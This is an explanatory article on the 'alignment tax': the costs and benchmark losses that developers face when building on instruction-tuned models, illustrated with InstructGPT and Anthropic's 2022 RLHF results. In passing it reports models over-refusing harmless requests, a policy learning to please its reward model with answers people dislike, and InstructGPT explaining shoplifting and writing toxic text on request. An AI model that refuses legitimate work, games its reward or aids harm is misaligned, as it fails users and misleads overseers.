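# The alignment tax on developers who build on fine-tuned language models

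## What an alignment tax is and who can pay it

An alignment tax is the disadvantage of an AI system trained to behave as people want, compared with a system without that training. The disadvantage may be worse results on some task, higher expenses, months of delay, or less freedom to adapt the system later. When a company trains a language model and sells it directly to the public, it is fairly easy to see who bears the tax. But for many products, one company trains and aligns the model, a second builds something on top of it, and the second company's customers use the result. The second company is then affected by training that it did not design and often cannot inspect.

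### From base model to product

The chain begins with a provider, the company that trains and releases the original model. The provider first trains a base model, which is a language model that has learned only to predict text. A base model may encode a great deal of knowledge but still be awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

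To make the base model more usable, the provider fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This usually starts with supervised examples, where people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the provider trains the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to stop harmful outputs, mostly by teaching the model to refuse. It can come last, but providers often mix it into the earlier steps. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

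The provider then releases the model, either as a hosted service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Downstream developers build products on it. Suppose one of them is a small firm that sells software for summarising hospital notes. It can write a prompt, which is standing instructions that precede each request, or fine-tune the model again on its own notes and summaries. If the provider's safety training has made the model tend to avoid drug doses, the firm will find out when summaries omit them, and its engineers will have to work around the problem or find another model.

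### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. In 2017 the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in *aligning adds time*, that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project that cut every corner. He assumed both projects had the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing resources, so that the difference in time would reflect alignment alone. He supported the claim largely by analogy with secure operating systems, hospital equipment, and space probes that nobody can correct after launch.

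Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax was the cost to him of insisting on the first. He posted his slides in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), where the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as the "extra technical cost for safety".

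The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual companies to do so or helping groups of companies agree that all of them will. The other is to reduce it through research, either by improving kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In Christiano's scheme, whoever builds the AI decides whether to pay, and downstream developers have no separate place.

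Later definitions vary in breadth. Wiktionary's covers only a loss of the system's capabilities. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* is broader, and warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. The broader definition fits the hospital-notes firm better, because much of the firm's loss would be engineers' hours.

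By 2021, researchers were using the term in experiments on language models as well as in arguments about future AI. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, and tested it. A few months later, OpenAI's researchers wrote in their InstructGPT paper that an alignment tax matters because it encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

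### Leike's three kinds, and a way to price one of them

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, described three kinds of alignment tax in a post called *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

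Leike gave figures from inside OpenAI for the second and third kinds of tax. His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-tuned model, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, its base model. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the percentage should shrink as base models grow more expensive, unless the provider chooses to spend more on aligning them, which Leike thought likely. The work ran in sequence: collect prompts, collect demonstrations, fine-tune on them, collect comparisons, train the reward models, run the reinforcement learning, and have people evaluate the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect that saving to last, because at some point the same techniques would stop working on more capable models.

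A loss of performance, such as a two-point drop on a reading test, is harder to put a price on. Leike proposed converting the loss into computing. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model performs at a lower level, Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to reach Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is "best-of-n" sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and the developer keeps the best.

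If the aligned model must always write two answers to match the unaligned model's one, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, the model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks, and he multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%. The correct figure is 30%. Over 100 tasks, the aligned model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other ten, for a total of 130 answers, while the unaligned model writes 100.

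The figures differ because Leike counts all four answers on the harder tasks as extra, although the unaligned model would also have to write one. The same method would give 200% for his first example, but he correctly gives 100%. In general, if a share *p* of tasks needs *n* answers and the rest need one, the tax is *p* × (*n* − 1). With the corrected figure, a developer who spends $1,000 a month on equally costly tasks would pay $1,300 instead of $1,400.

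The measure is useful here because it expresses a provider's training decision as a cost to the developer. Even with the arithmetic corrected, it leaves out the cost of picking the best of the four answers, which takes a scoring model, an automatic test or a person. It also works only if more computing restores the lost performance. If a model refuses a harmless request every time, no finite T makes up the difference, because each extra answer is another refusal. Leike counted such refusals as a possible further performance tax, one that customers' general preference for InstructGPT over base models would not reveal. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses.

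### Compared with what?

An alignment tax is a difference between two things, but researchers have used the term for different pairs and measured different quantities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it for lower scores on reasoning tests, worse calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and less varied output. A firm that writes advertising copy might suffer badly from less varied output and never notice a change in reasoning scores. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for how far a model's behaviour on other values shifts when an intervention pushes it towards one value. Across four models, that study found that interventions with similar success on the target value could have very different side effects.

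The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of what to measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the safety-aligned model's score. Between those two points, a commercial model can go through training on supervised examples, RLHF and safety training, and any of them may cause a loss. Comparing against the pretrained model is useful to a developer who can download both versions and must pick one, but it can't isolate the loss caused by safety training.

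A narrower baseline compares the model just before and just after one stage of training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with the average score of a reference model, usually the model before training on human preferences, and subtracts the model's average score after that training. This comes much closer to isolating the effect of the stage. But damage from earlier stages is present in both models and cancels out, so a provider could report a loss near zero for a model that falls well short of its base. Isolating the safety tax would require two copies of one model with the same further training, except that only one received the safety examples. Even then, the result would hold only for that model and those examples.

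Askell and colleagues had an unusually clean comparison because they did not need to retrain anything. They tested the same models with and without a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. But a prompt is a mild treatment, and they warned that heavier alignment methods might still reduce performance. They also found that changing the format of the Lambada questions moved scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason to distrust small differences between a base model and an instruction-tuned one when each needs its own style of question.

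An average across tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports how one recipe for training on preferences, repeated over eight runs, affected scores on three tasks. The score on an extraction task fell by 0.55, too little to distinguish from no change. It fell by 3.52 on a task involving JSON, a standard format for structured data, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The mean loss is about 11.4, but a developer whose product depends on routing would have lost far more than that, while one doing extraction would have lost almost nothing.

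Other measurements don't require an earlier version of the model. A researcher can count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The implied baseline is an assistant that answers all of these requests. The count measures only this fault, not the quality of the answers the model does give. For money and time, the baseline is a hypothetical project that brings the same model to market without alignment, so figures such as Leike's 5 to 20% are estimates by people involved in the work.

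Ranking published alignment taxes by size would be a mistake because studies measure them against many different baselines. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly avoided comparing numbers across papers when a difference in protocol changed what was being estimated.

Whether there is a tax at all can depend on the baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 is both far more useful and better aligned than its base model, the opposite of what a tax would predict. Leike agreed about usability, writing that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Neither observation rules out a loss on a particular task, because his definition applies to one capability at a time, and a model can be easier to use overall but worse at translation.

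A 2022 forum post, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, raises a more basic objection, which it calls fair, that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, so its alignment tax tells us nothing about how large the tax would be for making a dangerous system safe. That is a good reason not to project today's figures onto much more powerful AI. The objection matters less for the hospital-notes firm, which has to work with the training its provider did, whether or not that training counts as alignment.

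### The possible payers

A development tax falls first on the provider, who hires the researchers and pays for the feedback. The provider also bears the cost of delay, because while it works on alignment it earns nothing from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model. It may recover some of this through its prices, in which case downstream developers pay a share that isn't itemised.

When alignment makes a model perform worse, developers who build on it have to use more computing, fine-tune it again, or accept a worse product. They also take on work that benchmarks don't measure. Askell and colleagues noted that their criteria for a good assistant (helpful, honest and harmless) are partly subjective, and that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. For a firm with four engineers, that responsibility could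 be a heavier burden than a few lost points on a test. End users bear whatever the developer cannot fix or absorb, through higher prices, weaker answers or refusals.

A provider can avoid the alignment tax by skipping safety training, or a developer can avoid it by stripping that training out. Both save money, but any harm that follows may fall on people who never bought the product or agreed to the saving. Strictly, that harm comes from going without alignment and is not part of the tax. It seldom appears in the same table as the benchmark scores, which makes the tax look like pure waste.

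A reported tax therefore means little unless readers know what was lost, what baseline it was measured against, and who bore the loss. Published studies usually include what was lost, and readers can usually find the baseline with closer reading. Who bore the loss mostly has to be inferred, because an experiment that compares two sets of model weights doesn't involve customers.

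## InstructGPT and the test scores it lost

OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022 as a version of GPT-3 meant to follow customers' instructions. It makes a good first case because OpenAI published both the drops in the model's test scores and a breakdown of what customers asked such models to do.

GPT-3 was a base model, so a customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a request to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. Leike gave this example to the journalist Jeremy Kahn for *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer such requests and how the training affected its performance on other tasks.

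### Three steps of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, choosing them partly for how well they recognised sensitive text. The contractors wrote some of the prompts they worked on. The rest came from customers using an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models.

In the first step, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors had also written nearly nine in ten of the prompts. The second step used about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, and used the pairs to train a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.

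The third step needed no human labels. OpenAI took about 31,000 customer prompts, had the language model answer them, scored each answer with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It made these adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training ran for 256,000 rounds, each with one prompt and one answer, so each prompt came up about eight times.

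OpenAI did all this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It rewarded them for translating French or finding a date in a paragraph only when a customer had asked for that. The first models from the third step did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests.

### The PPO-ptx objective

OpenAI's remedy was to add a term to the quantity that the third step maximises. It called the new version PPO-ptx, and this is the version that the name InstructGPT refers to in the paper. In slightly simplified notation, the full objective is:

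objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( πᴿᴸ(y | x) / πˢᶠᵀ(y | x) ) ] + γ · E′[ log πᴿᴸ(x′) ]

Here φ stands for the parameters of the model being trained, πᴿᴸ for the probabilities that this model assigns to text, and πˢᶠᵀ for the probabilities assigned by the supervised model it started from. E is an average over customer prompts x and the model's own answers y. E′ is an average over passages x′ from GPT-3's original training text.

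The reward, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Only differences between scores are meaningful. If one answer scores 0.69 higher than another, the reward model predicts two-to-one odds that a contractor would prefer it.

The next part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It lowers the reward when the model makes an answer much more probable than the supervised model did. OpenAI set its weight, β, to 0.02. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model gives every token twice the probability that the supervised model did. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 50 × 0.69, or about 35, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.69. To offset that, the answer must be good enough to be preferred two to one over an answer with no penalty.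 OpenAI added the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a model trained too hard against it can learn to score well with answers that people don't like.

PPO-ptx adds the last term, which is larger when the model predicts ordinary pretraining text well, the same goal GPT-3 had in its original training. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8 for PPO-ptx and zero for plain PPO. The term and the reward are in different units, so a weight of 27.8 doesn't make the term 27.8 times as important as the reward. In the third step, OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every round of reinforcement learning. These examples were still a small fraction of GPT-3's original data, which is how OpenAI described them in its announcement to customers, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

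### What the models lost

Ouyang and colleagues highlighted losses on four tests. SQuADv2 contains questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP also contains questions about a paragraph, but answering them requires counting, comparing or arithmetic. Both are scored with F1, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the expected ones. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The fourth test is translation from French to English, scored with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

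These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, all on scales from 0 to 100. "With examples" means the prompt included solved cases before the real question. There were four extra passages for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 items for the other two.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
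| DROP | no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With no examples in the prompt, the model trained with plain PPO lost about a third of its SQuADv2 score, more than a third of its translation score and over half of its DROP score. Mixing pretraining data into the training raised its HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and, with examples in the prompt, brought its SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level. Its translation score stayed three to five points below GPT-3's.

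Scores on DROP hardly recovered when the prompt contained no examples. PPO had lowered the score by 14.5 points, and PPO-ptx recovered only about two of them. In the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO-ptx scored slightly lower than PPO, at 10.6 compared with 12.3. Yet the largest PPO-ptx model came within two points of GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included examples, so it had evidently kept most of the ability but wasn't using it without them.

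Part of the drop may come from F1 penalizing extra words. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies with a nine-word sentence containing those three words has a recall of 1 but a precision of one third, for an F1 of 0.5. Training on contractors' answers could well encourage full sentences. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and even if it is correct, full sentences would still be a problem for a developer whose software expects a bare answer.

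The supervised model also scored only 15.8 on DROP without examples, which suggests that much of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because that model was trained on the demonstrations 16 times, while the reinforcement learning models started from a version trained on them twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

On other tests, without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 at judging the sentiment of film reviews and scored ten points higher at judging whether one statement follows from another. It also improved on summarising, although the paper prints the same twelve scores for two different summarisation tests, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

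In the announcement, OpenAI told customers that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. The paper was more careful and acknowledged that InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. InstructGPT scored 12 points lower on DROP, so the paper's account is more accurate.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

The objective already penalized the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, so Ouyang and colleagues tried strengthening that penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They set γ to zero, measured the penalty against GPT-3 itself, and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. When they varied γ instead, a value of 20 or more recovered both scores with little loss of reward.

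The two terms apply to different text, which probably explains the result. OpenAI computed the KL penalty only on the model's answers to customers' prompts. A model could stay close to GPT-3 when writing advertisements while its French got worse, and the penalty would barely increase. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of the text from which GPT-3 had learned to translate and answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concluded that the pretraining data was critical for keeping the old capabilities.

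Their evidence for this is good but narrow. They compared only the smallest model, and DROP and SQuADv2 were also the tests they used to tune the remedy. The recoveries on HellaSwag and translation are more convincing because they didn't use those tests to choose γ. Longer training also reduced some of the benefit. When they doubled the number of training rounds for the small model, still mixing in pretraining data, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

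But the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in contains the falsehoods and bad habits it was trying to train out, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing it in could make some of them more likely. Their results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, are consistent with that warning. In one version of the test, the model was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. The largest PPO model gave true answers 94% of the time, compared with 61% for PPO-ptx and 44% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note in the paper's acknowledgements that the automatic scoring behind these percentages overstated the gains of the PPO models, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, it looks as though OpenAI gave up some truthfulness to recover some reading comprehension.

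Later researchers have treated this kind of loss as "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns from its own outputs. InstructGPT's largest PPO model did worse than the supervised one on SQuADv2 and translation, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because PPO was applied after supervised training and the PPO model's scores include the losses from both.

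There are now several variations on mixing. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers reversed the order by putting post-training data into pretraining, which helped small models forget less during later fine-tuning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes replaying a model's own earlier successes during reinforcement learning, which reduced lasting losses in mathematics and coding. Another approach averages the model's weights from before and after alignment.

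### Which customers lost out

Contractors sorted the customers' prompts into ten kinds of use. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement (45.6%), or brainstorming (11.2%). Classification and question answering, which dominate public tests because they are easy to score automatically, made up about 18%. Going by these figures, the losses affected a minority of customers.

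The minority may have been much smaller than 18%. That figure includes 12.4% for open questions, which the model answers from memory. Neither SQuADv2 nor DROP tests that kind of question. Questions about a supplied text were only 2.6% of prompts. Classification was 3.5%, and the one sentiment test in the paper showed no loss. Translation was part of the 6.6% for rewriting.

On the other hand, OpenAI's sample was a poor guide to heavy commercial use. It came entirely from the Playground, not from customers' live products. OpenAI also capped each customer at about 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared a long opening. A firm that ran one extraction prompt over a million invoices would barely have appeared in the data. Nor would a developer who had never moved off GPT-3, since the prompts came from people trying out an InstructGPT model. The percentages therefore reflect the variety of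 things people tried, but are weak evidence of volume or revenue.

InstructGPT was clearly better for most of those uses. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take three points. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a careful prompt with examples, as a competent developer would have given it. The test prompts had been written for InstructGPT, which could have biased the results in its favor, but Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

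OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks phrased as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on the kinds of tasks that public tests measure apparently did not work well for producing responses customers would like.

A developer whose product works from supplied documents had a more complicated choice. SQuADv2 and DROP test that kind of work, and InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on both when the prompt contained no examples. But on customers' prompts of this kind, which included summaries and questions about a text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The firm summarising hospital notes would probably have chosen InstructGPT, though a firm that needed to extract exact figures from tables of text might not have.

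The second firm had two ways to avoid the loss. It could stay with GPT-3, which Kahn reported was still available although InstructGPT had become the default, or it could put solved examples in its prompts. With four solved examples, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3 with none. Each example added a passage, so the model had to read roughly five times as much text for each question. On Leike's measure of extra computing, that is a tax of up to about 400% on reading the prompt, and it would apply to every request. Fewer examples might have been enough, but the paper gives scores only for none and four. In translation, InstructGPT with 15 examples still scored two points below GPT-3 with none.

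All these scores come from research models. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said it had deployed updated versions trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method, so the drop in performance that customers saw could have been larger or smaller.

### A tax on following instructions

Safety training probably doesn't explain these losses, because OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluations. The resulting model followed instructions even when it should not have. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it said that no method was guaranteed, then suggested using quiet aisles and switching bar codes. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

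InstructGPT would explain how to shoplift, so learning to refuse did not cause its drop in French translation scores. Its results show a performance tax from instruction tuning but provide almost no evidence about the safety tax. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model trained to refuse might over-generalise and refuse innocuous requests. They suggested that developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses, because applications differ in risk, but left this to future work.

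### What OpenAI paid

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest supervised model and 60 for the largest PPO-ptx model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The two alignment runs therefore added 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.8%, which agrees with OpenAI's statement to customers that its procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining.

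Some of that 1.8% went to protecting the test scores. Mixing in pretraining data at the ratio OpenAI chose doubled the training time. If computing rose in proportion, about 30 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, or 0.8% of GPT-3's total, went to recovering the scores. In effect, OpenAI accepted a little more development tax so that its customers would face a smaller performance tax. In preliminary experiments, contractors gave somewhat better ratings to models trained with four times as much pretraining data, but training took a few times as long, and OpenAI chose the lower ratio.

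The 1.8% covers only the final runs, not the contractors' pay, the researchers' salaries, or the runs used to choose β, γ and the other hyperparameters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and experimental runs together came to a fraction of GPT-3's cost, but they didn't give the fraction. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost includes all these expenses.

The two percentages have different denominators, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but together they limit the share of InstructGPT's cost that could have gone to computing for the alignment runs. If computing for the final run had been GPT-3's only development cost, and a unit of computing cost the same in both projects, the alignment runs would account for 1.8 points of Leike's 5 to 20, or between 9% and 36%. GPT-3 had other costs, so the true share is lower. If Leike's guess is about right, at least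 roughly two thirds of InstructGPT's cost was for people and experiments.

More recent estimates also show that the final training run can be a small part of a project's spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. These figures cover whole companies in a later period, so they can't correct the InstructGPT number, but they are a reason not to treat 1.8% as the whole cost.

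The 1.8% figure also does not describe current practice. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much computing in pretraining as in later training. From late 2024, companies found ways to use far more computing in those later stages to improve models' reasoning. That computing is mainly for capability, so it should not all be counted as alignment tax.

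### Would customers choose the unaligned model?

Ouyang and colleagues cared about losing a few points on a reading test because a technique with a high alignment tax may never be adopted. If alignment makes a model worse at tasks that matter to people, they argued, people have an incentive to use unaligned models. They were thinking mostly of much more capable future systems. Since they had removed most of the losses, they presented RLHF as a "low-tax" technique.

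The argument requires customers to notice the loss and mind it more than they value the gains. The paper contains a fairly direct test of this, because PPO and PPO-ptx differ mainly in the size of the loss. With no examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 16 points higher than its PPO counterpart on SQuADv2 and 10 points higher on translation. Yet contractors who compared answers to customers' prompts rated the two about equally, and both well above GPT-3. If customers judged as the contractors did, even PPO's larger loss would have driven few of them away. Those ratings gave OpenAI little commercial reason to double its training time.

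Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But when given examples in the prompt, the small model scored 27.7 in translation and 55.9 on HellaSwag, while the large GPT-3 scored 39.9 and 79.1. Preferences on everyday prompts and scores on academic tests largely measured different things. Kahn concluded that the tests may be a poor proxy for what businesses want.

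But an average preference isn't enough to predict what a particular developer would do. A developer whose product answered questions about documents, with no room for examples in the prompt, would have seen scores of 64.3 for GPT-3 and 43.7 for plain PPO. Such customers had a strong incentive to keep using the unaligned model, which the average hides. The paper's argument is stronger as a claim about them than about the market as a whole.

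Leike later put the general claim more strongly in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, writing that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch between models. A model with a 10% performance tax costs 10% more to use for the same results. His example was DALL·E 2, which lost ground to image generators with fewer safety measures, though he noted that they differed in other ways too. InstructGPT had far larger losses on some tests but still pleased most of its users because it was so much easier to work with than GPT-3. It would lose that advantage against a rival that followed instructions equally well and had smaller losses on the tests.

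The best evidence would be which model customers chose. Kahn reported that, according to Leike, beta customers much preferred InstructGPT, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives the share who stayed with GPT-3 or describes what they used it for.

A developer who wants to avoid the alignment tax by going back to a base model will now probably have to find one at another company. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-3 models for replacement in January 2024 with two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. It then set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both in *Deprecations*, its list of retiring models, and recommended small GPT-5 models in their place. By November, neither base model was on the list of upcoming shutdowns.

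## Anthropic's 2022 assistants, where small models lost and large ones gained

In April 2022, three months after OpenAI released InstructGPT, Anthropic reported that similar training had raised its large models' scores on standard tests and lowered its small models' scores. The dividing line was about 10 billion parameters, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Many products use models below that size because smaller models are cheaper and faster.

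Anthropic could see this pattern because it had trained models of seven sizes: 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues used the same sizes as Askell and colleagues had a few months earlier. Anthropic trained all seven models on 400 billion tokens of text and gave them the same basic design, so size was nearly the only difference between them.

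### A prompt, then reinforcement learning

Askell and colleagues had tested alignment by prompt alone. The prompt raised large models' coding scores but lowered those of small models, which the researchers thought it confused. It was roughly 6,000 tokens long, and the models could take in only 8,192 tokens at once. Even with a large model, a developer using the prompt would have had about a quarter of that space left for a customer's document, and would have had to process the prompt with every request.

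Their way round this was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though the prompt were there. Let C be the prompt, X ordinary text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the new one. Training minimises

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

which is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it. When contractors compared the two, they preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time.

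Bai and colleagues started from distilled models and added RLHF. Crowdworkers talked mostly with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the better reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Both sets of choices were used to train a preference model, which does the same job as OpenAI's reward model. Anthropic then trained the language models to produce replies that the preference model scored highly. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic used no supervised demonstrations and did not mix in pretraining text to protect test scores.

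The seven tests were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard versions of the science test ARC, and TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the smaller models' average score, a loss that Bai and colleagues called severe. The two largest models improved on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no solved examples, and scored about the same as before when examples were included. The paper shows these results in graphs, not tables, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

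The figure of 10 billion is imprecise because Anthropic had no model between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The change from loss to gain could come anywhere in that range, which now includes many popular open-weight models.

Size cannot fully explain why Anthropic's large models gained. The largest InstructGPT model was more than three times as big as Anthropic's largest and still lost points. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, plain PPO lowered the largest InstructGPT model's score, while Anthropic's two largest models gained. The choice of tests may also have helped Anthropic. Its seven tests did not include translation, SQuADv2 or DROP, where InstructGPT lost most, and five of them were multiple choice. On TriviaQA, the only test without gains, the model has to answer in its own words.

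The feedback may also have suited the large models better. Almost all of it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so small models' replies differed from those the preference model had learned to judge. Bai and colleagues mentioned this as a possible caveat and found small models harder to keep stable during training.

Later work gives some support to the idea that the training method, as well as their size, hurt small models. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, applied RLHF to five models of 70 to 410 million parameters and traced the failures to three faults. Some software silently froze the weights it was supposed to train, low-precision arithmetic produced huge errors, and extreme rewards pushed models into incoherent text. After they fixed these faults, training was stable at every size.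 They argue that success depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward, not on the number of parameters. But their main result is an improvement in predicted human preference in some set-ups, scored by a reward model trained on artificially damaged text. This leaves open whether the models lost other abilities.

### Coding and summarising

A firm with a specialist product cares more about performance in its specialty than about average scores on general tests. Bai and colleagues tested two specialties, coding and summarising, and concluded that alignment was fully compatible with both, though their evidence is better for coding.

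Anthropic took models that had already had extra training on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF, with feedback that contained almost no code. The small models then did worse and the large ones better on HumanEval, which gives a model the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then runs the model's code to see if it works. Anthropic left out the model of about 3 billion parameters because its training was unstable, so for coding the dividing line falls within an even wider range, between 810 million and 13 billion parameters.

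RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, which could hurt a developer who generates many attempts and keeps one that works. To check, Bai and colleagues measured how often at least one of *k* attempts passed, for *k* from 1 to 100, using the best sampling settings for each model. The aligned 52-billion-parameter model beat its unaligned version at every *k*, but the gains were modest, and prompting the unaligned model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better. When the prompt contained buggy code, the aligned models did no better than the unaligned ones.

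So a developer with a large coding model lost nothing on this test, but could have had the same benefit from a prompt. The order of training also limits how far the result applies to downstream developers. Anthropic taught the model to code first and aligned it afterwards, while a firm that buys an aligned model and fine-tunes it on its own data trains in the opposite order. Bai and colleagues expected that order to work too, but said they had not demonstrated it.

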